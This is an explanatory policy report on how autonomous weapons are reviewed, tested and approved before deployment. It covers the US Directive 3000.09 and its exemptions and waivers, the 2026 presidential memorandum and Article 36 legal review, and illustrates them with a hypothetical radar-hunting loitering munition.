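# Review, testing and approval of autonomous weapons before deployment, and their effect on human control

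## What autonomous weapons are and what is decided before they are used

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Navies have relied on such weapons since the early 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles, and other types search for radars on land. Nobody has to act between activation and strike, so people decide much of what the weapon will attack when they write the requirement, design the controls, test the weapon, review its legality and approve it for service. Human control means people's ability to decide, limit, supervise and stop a weapon's use of force. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of this control people can secure before a weapon reaches its users, and how much has to stay with the commander and the operator.

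### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

Most definitions resemble the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and say that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many states share it. It classifies a weapon by what it does, so a fairly simple machine can qualify, with or without artificial intelligence.

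The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack and then destroys itself in the strike. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the crew launches the Harpy into a predefined area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks any match without anyone confirming the target.

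A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The American HARM missile, which homes on radar emissions, is semi-autonomous when a pilot fires it at one known radar, because the pilot has picked the target and the missile only refines its aim. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific group", but not a model of tank. Ordering a weapon to hit the radars of a particular battery on a ridge is therefore semi-autonomous use, while ordering it to hit any radar of a given type in a valley is autonomous use.

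An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The best-known example is Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles. It entered service in 1980 and can search for targets, track them, fire and check whether it has hit, all without input from the crew. The crew can order it to hold fire, but it still counts as autonomous because it will shoot if they do nothing.

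Many weapons can move between these categories with a change of settings. Sari notes that a homing missile starts to become an autonomous weapon when its users widen the release settings so that it may lock on to any member of a target class within a search area. A weapon can also become autonomous when it loses its radio link, if its designers allow it. The Department of Defense's earlier directive, from 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost contact would not select new targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, discuss "last mile targeting" in drones, in which software takes over from an operator whose connection has failed.

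Some definitions are much narrower. Britain's defence ministry wrote in 2017 that an autonomous system must be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it say it had no autonomous weapons. It has since softened the wording. Some scholars require the weapon to change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, while operating. Lundgren and Wood object that this settles the argument by definition, because nobody could adequately test or lawfully field a weapon that rewrote itself in combat. Their objection seems right, and is a reason to use the broad standard definition here.

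The newest definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty whose parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. In September 2026, its expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Many delegations had opposed the word "lethal" because, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, they held that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it, and that the law does not distinguish between lethal and non-lethal weapons.

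The phrase "operating together" may cause more trouble for reviewers. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the looser wording could cover a network where one sensor finds a target today and a different one finds it tomorrow. Officials need to know what a weapon consists of to test and approve it, and under this wording they may not know in advance. The definition is not binding so far. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that the treaty's review conference in November ended without launching treaty negotiations.

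### From requirement to attack

A hypothetical weapon helps show who decides what. Suppose an air force wants a loitering munition that attacks the radars of enemy air-defence batteries. It can fly for two hours, carries a radio receiver and a library of radar signatures, and dives on any emitter that matches. The offices below are American because the United States has published unusually detailed information about which office is responsible for what.

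First, the commanders who run US operations around the world report what they need, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses the military requirement and the performance the weapon must reach. In this case, the commanders expect the enemy to jam their radio links, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes is a common reason for wanting autonomy. So they ask for a munition that can still strike when it has lost contact. By doing so, they accept, years before anyone launches the weapon, that in some attacks nobody will be able to call it off.

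In the design stage, the air force and its contractor decide what the crew will see and be able to change. Under the directive, the display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. To turn these requirements into engineering, the designers must decide, for example, whether a munition that has lost its link carries on, circles, or deliberately crashes on empty ground. Their decision will apply in every later attack unless they give the crew a way to change it.

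Development tests then measure how the parts perform, such as how often the receiver mistakes a civilian air-traffic radar for a military one. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the standards for these tests and assesses the risk of failure. The worst failure is an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense requires an "acceptable" risk of unintended engagement rather than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. Officials must therefore decide how much risk to accept, even if they never state it as a number.

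Operational tests try the munition in realistic conditions, against opponents who switch off their radars, move them and set out decoys. The air force runs the tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the offices that buy weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were rigorous and realistic enough. The findings shape the approved conditions of use, meaning the targets, places, durations and environments for which the weapon has passed review and testing. Testers who flew the munition only over desert, for example, would have learned little about how it performs in a port city full of ships' radars.

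Government lawyers examine whether the law would forbid the weapon in some or all circumstances, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of states that have joined the protocol. For the radar hunter, they might insist that its library contain only military signatures. Three top defence officials then decide whether the air force may field the munition. A ​panel of three also had to approve it before formal development. The two panels differ in one seat, which the under secretary for research and engineering holds before development and the under secretary for acquisition holds before fielding. This American procedure also includes two legal reviews, the first a preliminary one before development, when the design is still cheap to change.

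Training and doctrine come next, and the air force must certify that operators have learned what the system can do and where it fails. After fielding, the regional commander must use the munition in line with its design, testing, training and approval. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, mission or environment can require a new review. Finally, a commander and crew plan a single attack, such as one against two types of radar in a particular valley on a particular afternoon, and choose among the options that earlier decisions left open.

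Researchers group these steps differently. Lena Trabucco, in the journal *International Law Studies*, divides the decisions into design and development, operational deployment, and tactical engagement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute emphasizes procurement, which it describes as the phase in which buyers carry out legal reviews and assurance and specify how people and machine will interact. This description comes from its note for a March 2026 briefing, on the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

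### Four ways to control an attack

The crew controls the munition most directly by choosing its target. They can do this before launch by giving it the location and signature of one known radar, which requires good intelligence but no radio link. They can also choose the target in flight, by looking at what the munition has found and approving one emitter. For that, the designers must have provided a link that works at the needed range, a display that shows the crew enough to judge, and a mode in which the munition waits for an answer, since no one can add such a mode on the day of the attack.

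A crew that cannot choose the individual radar can still limit the attack in advance. They might confine the munition to an area twenty kilometres wide for forty minutes and load only two radar signatures from the library. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW expert group, lists limits of this sort, on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It adds that the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. These limits still apply when the radio link is jammed, which is a condition in which forces want autonomy. However, they depend on the munition's equipment. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, a munition without a backup may drift out of its area while its instruments show it inside.

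Limiting the target type to military radars in this example makes it much less likely that the target will have become a civilian object by the time the munition arrives, though people may still be living next to the radar. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars among "military objectives by nature", along with tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but has gone back to carrying passengers before the strike.

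Supervision with the power to stop an attack is the hardest arrangement to design. It needs a two-way link, a useful display, an abort command, and enough time. Suppose the munition takes twelve seconds from match to impact, the alert takes two seconds to reach the operator, and the abort signal takes two seconds to get back. The operator then has eight seconds to look, understand and act. A thirty-second pause before the dive would raise that to thirty-eight, but the enemy crew might use the pause to switch off the radar and drive away. The designers decide how to make this trade-off, and the operator has to work within the time they allow. Even a long pause may achieve little if the operator is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

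Finally, a commander can decide not to launch. This control requires no special electronics, and jamming cannot remove it. To decide well, the commander needs to know where testers flew the munition, which decoys fooled it, and how often it picked the wrong emitter. A commander who has heard only that the weapon is "approved" has little to base the decision on. If there is no working abort command, the decision to launch is the last one a person makes about the attack.

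States do not agree on which of these controls an attack needs. When the CCW group adopted its text in September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of use, according to the United Nations transcript.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets minimum requirements for all four. Attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians (distinction). They must not carry out attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate (proportionality). They must also take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target and choosing means that reduce harm to civilians (precaution).

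The crew of the radar hunter knows what category of object the munition will strike but not which one, and Sari considers this a real legal difficulty. The ICRC's view, as Sari reads it, is that the operator must verify the target in full before launch. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can complete it at activation. Not knowing the specific target also makes it hard to judge proportionality. A radar in an empty field and a radar beside a clinic call for different judgements, and a crew that does not know which one the munition will find cannot make either, unless it has set the search area so that no likely radar site has civilians nearby.

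### Five positions and three questions

People disagree about where human control should be secured. US policy relies on senior officials, who must confirm before development and again before fielding that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the weapon's use of force. Others see legal review as one step in a chain in which designers, testers, lawyers, commanders and operators share control. Advocates of certification would accept proven performance in place of an operator's control if the weapon, or the weapon with its crew, meets a stated standard. Supporters of binding rules on use, including the ICRC, want human judgement and firm limits in every attack, however well the weapon performed in tests. Others would approve weapons faster and correct them from experience in the field, because slow review has its own drawbacks.

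These camps disagree about what tests before deployment can show about a weapon's behaviour in war, and about whether operators who choose targets or supervise attacks improve the results. They also disagree about who should review these weapons and what power reviewers should have to reject them.

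## Approval by senior officials: the United States directive

The United States tries to secure human judgement through weapon design, and holds some of its most senior defence officials responsible for that design. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012. A former official whose Pentagon office later rewrote it describes it in War on the Rocks as the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. The current version is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It is an internal rule, so the department's leaders can change it without asking Congress.

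### Why the standard is judgement

Under the directive's central rule, designers must let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the department kept this wording when it revised the rest, and that American diplomats have based their position at the UN on it.

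Operators can use only the controls built into a weapon, and the best argument for senior approval is that it can get those controls included. For the radar-hunting munition described earlier, somebody has to insist on an abort command and a firm limit on the search area while engineers can still add them cheaply. The future operator is in no position to do this, and the air force and its contractor may be in a hurry. An official who can stop the programme has leverage over both. Because three such officials must agree, the service that wants the weapon cannot approve it alone.

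One reason not to require an operator to control every shot is speed. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have seconds to respond, and could lose the ship if they had to approve each shot. Another reason is jamming. The former official in War on the Rocks cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that forces need AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

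Another, less obvious reason concerns the difference between control and judgement: a person can have one without much of the other. An operator who approves twenty targets an hour from blurred pictures controls every shot but judges very little. A commander who sends the radar hunter into an empty valley for forty minutes, with two military signatures in its library, has exercised a good deal of judgement but may have no radio link to the weapon. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that US policy does not require a "human in the loop", although many people believe it does.

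This flexibility makes it hard for anyone outside the process to tell what the standard requires. The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase still lacks a clear definition. Officials therefore decide what it means for each weapon separately.

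The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, who headed the policy office responsible for it in 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its drafters see this as a strength, because a list of banned weapons would soon be out of date. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The two sides disagree about whether officials who are allowed to approve any weapon will reject the ones they should.

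### Two approvals

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sit on both the panel that reviews a weapon before formal development and the one that reviews it before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first decision, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, joins them for the second. All three members of a panel must approve the weapon. Under the 2012 version of the directive, a single under secretary for research and purchasing took part at both stages. Scharre explains that the department split that job in 2018.

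Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. In both cases, engineers have outlined the weapon but not finished it, so changes are still affordable.

At this stage the officials must verify seven things. For the radar hunter, they would confirm that the design gives commanders and crews the capabilities to exercise judgement, that the munition will complete its attacks within the intended time and area, and that it accounts for the risk to everything else nearby when choosing targets. They would also confirm that the design reduces the probability and consequences of failures, that there are adequate plans for realistic testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. If the munition uses AI, they must also verify that there are plans to follow the department's ethical principles for AI.

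Before fielding, the air force must go beyond plans and demonstrate that the munition's capabilities, displays, tactics and training allow people to exercise appropriate judgement and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Testers must have assessed the munition under realistic conditions and shown that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. The air force also needs a system to monitor changes in the environment, the incoming data or the way units use the weapon. "Fielding" covers any operational use, including that of prototypes, but not exercises or experiments. A service that sent twenty experimental munitions to a war would therefore need this approval too.

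Before development, officials must specifically verify the limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets, but neither item is on the checklist for fielding. The general policy still requires tests to provide confidence that the finished munition respects its limits, but it would be safer to make the officials confirm this again once they have test results, since before development they have only a design to assess.

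The 2023 revision also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the senior officials. DefenseScoop (2023) lists its members as representatives of the policy, purchasing and research offices, the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Joint Staff and the General Counsel. The group cannot approve or reject a weapon. It can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the service asks.

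A change to the purchasing rules may matter more. Under the 2012 policy, Scharre writes, the purchasing process did not require a programme office to consider whether its weapon needed review. The Under Secretary for Acquisition must now make sure that purchasing rules require a written record whenever a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. This makes the question harder to overlook but does not ensure a good answer, because the directive does not require the working group or anyone else outside the programme to confirm the exemption.

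The checks on AI depend partly on staff that the Pentagon has struggled to hire. In 2022 the Pentagon put one office in charge of overseeing its responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found in an audit that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

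### Tests, limits and later changes

The directive's testing requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Engineers must verify and validate the hardware and software. Testers must try the weapon against adversaries who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour when the parts work together. The directive defines "failure" broadly enough to include failures caused by decoys, jamming and human error. If an enemy lures the radar hunter to a decoy emitter beside a clinic, the air force cannot leave that out of its assessment on the grounds that the enemy caused it.

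The 2012 text required these measures to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated. The 2023 text requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. But somebody must then decide how much confidence is sufficient, and the directive gives no figure. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it links the amount of testing to the harm that an unintended engagement could do. The directive's section on testing still states that its purpose is to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, so a reviewer could cite that section to argue for holding a programme to the older standard.

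The 2023 text is stricter than the earlier one, which limited only how long an engagement could last. It also limits the geographic area and allows for other environmental and operational limits. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography". However, the directive sets no maximum time or area. The limits must match what commanders and operators intend, and a commander might intend a very large area.

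A radar-hunting munition that is required to break off or ask its operator can only break off if its radio link is jammed. It may keep searching inside its area until its time runs out, but it must then stop, even if it has just found a radar. Designers have to make it stop without a radio signal, which is difficult if the enemy is also interfering with its navigation.

The rules on displays and switches, described in the previous section, are meant to help operators make informed decisions about targets. The 2023 revision added that relevant staff must be able to understand, audit and explain the weapon's technologies and data sources. Scharre connects this requirement with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks whose workings are often hard to explain. The word "appropriate" qualifies this requirement too, so it is unclear how fully an engineer would have to explain a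 neural network that recognises radars.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. Scharre considers this requirement one of the most consequential additions of 2023. Updating the signature of a radar already in the munition's library would probably not require new approval. Adding ships' radars and sending the munition over a busy strait should require it, because both the targets and the environment would change. Many software updates fall between these examples, and the directive does not define "substantially".

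Smaller changes still require tests. Suppose the radar hunter has four operating states: cruising, searching, waiting for approval and diving. Engineers use a "state transition matrix" to record which state can follow which. An update that lets the munition go straight from searching to diving changes the matrix, so the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may require new operational tests of the whole system. The update would also remove the step where a person chose the target, so the munition would need senior review as well.

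### Which weapons are exempt

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
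- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

A Phalanx defending a crewed ship belongs to the second group. C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* describes an autonomous missile, in service since 2012, that can act as a jammer and a decoy. The fourth exemption covers this kind of weapon when it jams enemy equipment. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all.

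The rest of the policy still applies to an exempt weapon. Its designers must allow for appropriate human judgement, its makers must test it, and government lawyers must review it. The exemption removes only the requirement that three senior officials from outside the programme confirm that all this has been done.

The 2023 revision widened the defensive exemptions. Previously, according to Scharre, people had to be in the same place as a supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now a crew can supervise it remotely over a network. The revision also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which Scharre notes does not require the weapon to be intercepting sudden or massed attacks. These changes suit a force that uses many drones, but remote supervision depends on a communications link that an enemy can attack.

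### What the exemptions do to design

Senior review takes effort and may end in refusal, so a developer has a reason to build a system that does not need it. The table shows how the directive applies to five versions of the radar hunter.

| Version of the munition | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew selects one known radar, and tactics keep other radars out of the seeker's view | Semi-autonomous | No |
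| It searches, shows the crew what it has found and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It normally waits for approval, but may attack on its own if it loses its link | Autonomous, because it has an autonomous mode | Yes |
| It attacks any matching radar in an area unless the crew aborts | Operator-supervised, but used to attack | Yes |
| It attacks any matching radar and has no abort command | Autonomous | Yes |

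The air force can most easily avoid review by having the crew choose every target. This rewards it for keeping a person in the decision, which is good if the crew has a clear picture of the situation and enough time. But it works against the reason for buying the munition. If an enemy jams the link, the second version will circle over a radar without receiving approval to attack. Adding an autonomous mode for lost links would solve this but also trigger senior review. It is sensible to make the air force decide whether the ability to fight through jamming is worth the extra scrutiny.

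The incentive could also lead a developer to meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon with minimal human approval, such as by showing an operator a small picture and allowing four seconds to press a button. The directive requires that operators keep control over the choice of targets and understand the display, but if the weapon is exempt from senior review, no senior official has to check whether four seconds is enough. People might have more influence over the result with a well-tested autonomous munition confined to an empty valley, yet that weapon would face the stricter review.

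The line also depends heavily on intentions and instructions. Under the directive's glossary, a munition that locks on after launch is still semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. Two identical munitions could therefore fall into different categories because their manuals differ. A developer who wanted to avoid review could keep the capable seeker and write narrower instructions. The directive tries to close this gap by forbidding regional commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval. Compliance then depends on a commander in wartime, who will know that the munition can do more than its exemption allows.

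Making the munition operator-supervised would not normally exempt it, because that exemption is for defence and the radar hunter is used to attack. However, the clause on uncrewed vehicles, read literally, might cover a supervised radar hunter that protects a drone boat by destroying the coastal radar tracking it. The Pentagon's lawyers might well reject that reading, but the wording does not clearly exclude it.

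All of this is inferred from the directive's text and does not show that developers have changed a design or a manual to avoid review. Another explanation for their caution is better documented. The former official in War on the Rocks recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 policy prohibited autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn described the same widespread misperception in Lawfare in 2023. Developers who believed this had a reason to avoid autonomous modes whatever they thought of the review. If the revision corrected the misunderstanding, the incentive to qualify for an exemption may matter more now than it did before 2023, because more developers will see autonomy as an option if they accept review.

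### Waivers and what is known about reviews

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials in senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the procedure. The deputy secretary can set aside the approvals and the checks that go with them. The duties to design for human judgement, test the weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere in the directive, so a waiver under this clause does not remove them. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

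The clause is easy to defend when an air force is at war and its signals are being jammed, because delaying a useful munition for months can also lead to deaths. But in urgent cases, testers have had the least time and the service most wants to believe that the weapon works.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex. The requirement will also apply to any directive that replaces the current one. Congress also expanded existing reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons to include legal reviews.

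The notice requirement is useful but limited. Congress may learn of a waiver a month after the weapon has gone into use, and section 1061 gives it no power to block waivers. The section doesn't require the department to publish the notices. A weapon that a programme office has classed as semi-autonomous needs no waiver, so Congress would receive no notice if the office chose that classification by mistake or for convenience.

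The public knows very little about the reviews. In 2019, when the policy was seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required senior review for any weapon. When the outlet returned to the subject in 2023, it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the process. To explain the 2019 statement, the outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver.

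The first of these statements could have several explanations. Perhaps no service wanted such a weapon, or perhaps some did but gave up the autonomous mode because they thought the rules banned it or because they wanted to avoid the review. The statement is therefore poor evidence about the effect of the exemptions. It does show that for at least its first seven years the review had no record of approvals or refusals by which anyone could judge it. Supporters of the directive can fairly say that its design rules still applied throughout those years.

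### Disputes over the categories

Critics have focused on how hard it can be to assign a weapon to a category, because so much depends on the category. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the department's definitions are too imprecise because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on the mode in which they operate. Its example is the C-RAM, a system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

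The 2023 text largely resolves this complaint for senior review. A weapon with any autonomous mode counts as autonomous, and officials then only have to decide whether its intended use fits an exemption. Scharre cites the Navy's Aegis combat system as a weapon with several levels of autonomy. The clause is less helpful to a commander who wants to know which rules apply to a particular setting on a given day.

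In a newer objection, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, even though the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones may be making the important choices. They want the directive to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is separate software that commands one.

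If the radar hunter receives its target from such a program, the munition viewed alone looks semi-autonomous, since it strikes only the radar it has been given. But the directive defines an operator as a person, so a choice made by software is not an operator's choice, and the munition and program together amount to an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande are right that the existing definition already supports this conclusion. The practical difficulty is that different offices may buy the munition and the program, and each may reasonably report that its own product does not select and engage targets by itself.

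The proposal goes too far in including any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That seems to cover software that only suggests targets to an operator, which the directive deliberately treats as semi-autonomous. A narrower fix would be to make one office responsible for the whole chain from sensor to strike, and have it classify the chain as a whole.

Rewriting the directive from scratch has less support. In its earlier analysis, CSIS saw no need for a broad rewrite and said the congressionally chartered National Security Commission on AI agreed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise calls for an update, and finds that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

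### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year afterwards. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules, although the department may have prepared or adopted a revision without announcing it.

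In the memorandum, Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI, and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also requires rigorous testing, and AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It is unclear from these instructions whether a revised directive would keep the two senior approvals. It could keep them and shorten the paperwork, or widen the exemptions so far that few weapons would need approval.

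The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. On its own, controllability is a weaker standard. An air force that learned its munition had struck the wrong radar, and then corrected the software, would arguably have shown controllability even though no one had exercised judgement over the attack. Trump did not order the department to replace one standard with the other, but the new directive's wording on this point will matter more than most of the rest.

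The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially alter an AI system that forces rely on. Liang recounts that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Under the memorandum's approach, the government sets the limits on a weapon's autonomy, so the content of its directive matters more.

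The review process is under pressure from two directions. Liang reports that a Senate committee has backed a bill that would write the review process into law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in November to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

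## Legal review as one step in a chain of human control

American policy gives the decisive approvals to a few senior officials. Many of the lawyers who work on autonomous weapons, especially in Australia and Britain, would instead spread responsibility among everyone who shapes the weapon. They hold that existing law is enough if each state reviews its weapons properly and people exercise control at every stage, from setting the first requirements to carrying out the attack. States in the CCW talks still disagree about whether existing law is enough, according to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

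### Control spread over a weapon's life

Australia set out this idea in a 2019 paper for the CCW group on what it called a "system of control". According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, Australia described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself" through controls on a weapon's design, development, training and use. Lauren Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, uses the example of a soldier's rifle, where pulling the trigger is the last of many human decisions about the shot (Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*). Before the soldier fires, a government has chosen to buy the rifle, testers have checked that it performs as expected, and lawyers have confirmed that this performance is lawful in normal use. Instructors have taught the soldier the rifle's limits, and commanders have restricted when the soldier may shoot.

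The Australian system has nine stages. It begins with a government's strategic priorities, passes through testing and legal review before the weapon enters service, and continues with rules of engagement and targeting directives. After each operation, the military evaluates what happened and feeds the findings back to the other stages. If the earlier choices are good enough, Sanders writes, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. For example, if a weapon cannot weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which changes with the time, the place and the course of the battle, programmers or commanders can bar it from striking whenever that weighing is required.

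Britain takes a similar approach. Its defence ministry's 2022 AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, sets requirements for a system's whole life and makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for applying them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes two researchers at the ministry's laboratory, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, who want more than limits set in advance. They call for modes of operation that let people intervene and that require human input at specific steps.

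Trabucco's three-part study looks more closely at what developers, commanders and operators can each do. Her summary in Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, starts with developers, who choose the training data, the software architecture and the operator's display. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and limit its area, targets and time. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it when an attack is going wrong. But they may be tired, overloaded or too slow for the machine, and Trabucco concludes that in some ways they have the least control of anyone in the chain.

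An imaginary case in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, also by Trabucco, shows why the earlier stages matter. A drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators for permission to strike. They are still deliberating when it fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operators had meaningful control. The case supports this, because somebody designed the drone to fire if the operators didn't answer, and a planner authorised it to strike in remote areas without making sure it would hold fire near homes. Either person could have prevented the attack months earlier, when there was no deadline.

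The position also rests on Trabucco's argument that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons and their users comply with the law. The campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 asked for adequate information about the attack, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for the result. Trabucco objects that the law already requires the information, that requiring a positive action for each attack gives up the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes too late to affect what the weapon does.

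In the JURIST article, Elliot Winter places such permissive readings outside mainstream scholarly and diplomatic opinion. He counts Tim McFarland among the scholars who hold them, but McFarland's position is less permissive than that suggests. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland finds that the law sets no fixed amount of intervention but does require that people be able to intervene enough to meet whatever legal duties they normally have in an operation. This standard is useful to a reviewer, who can go through the duties one by one and ask who will carry out each of them, and with what controls.

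### What Article 36 requires

A state that has joined Additional Protocol I must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. "Acquires" covers purchases, so a country that buys the radar-hunting munition from abroad must review it even if the seller's lawyers already have. "Studies" means the duty starts before anyone has built the weapon. The state must determine whether using the weapon would, in some or all circumstances, break the protocol or any other international rule that applies to that state.

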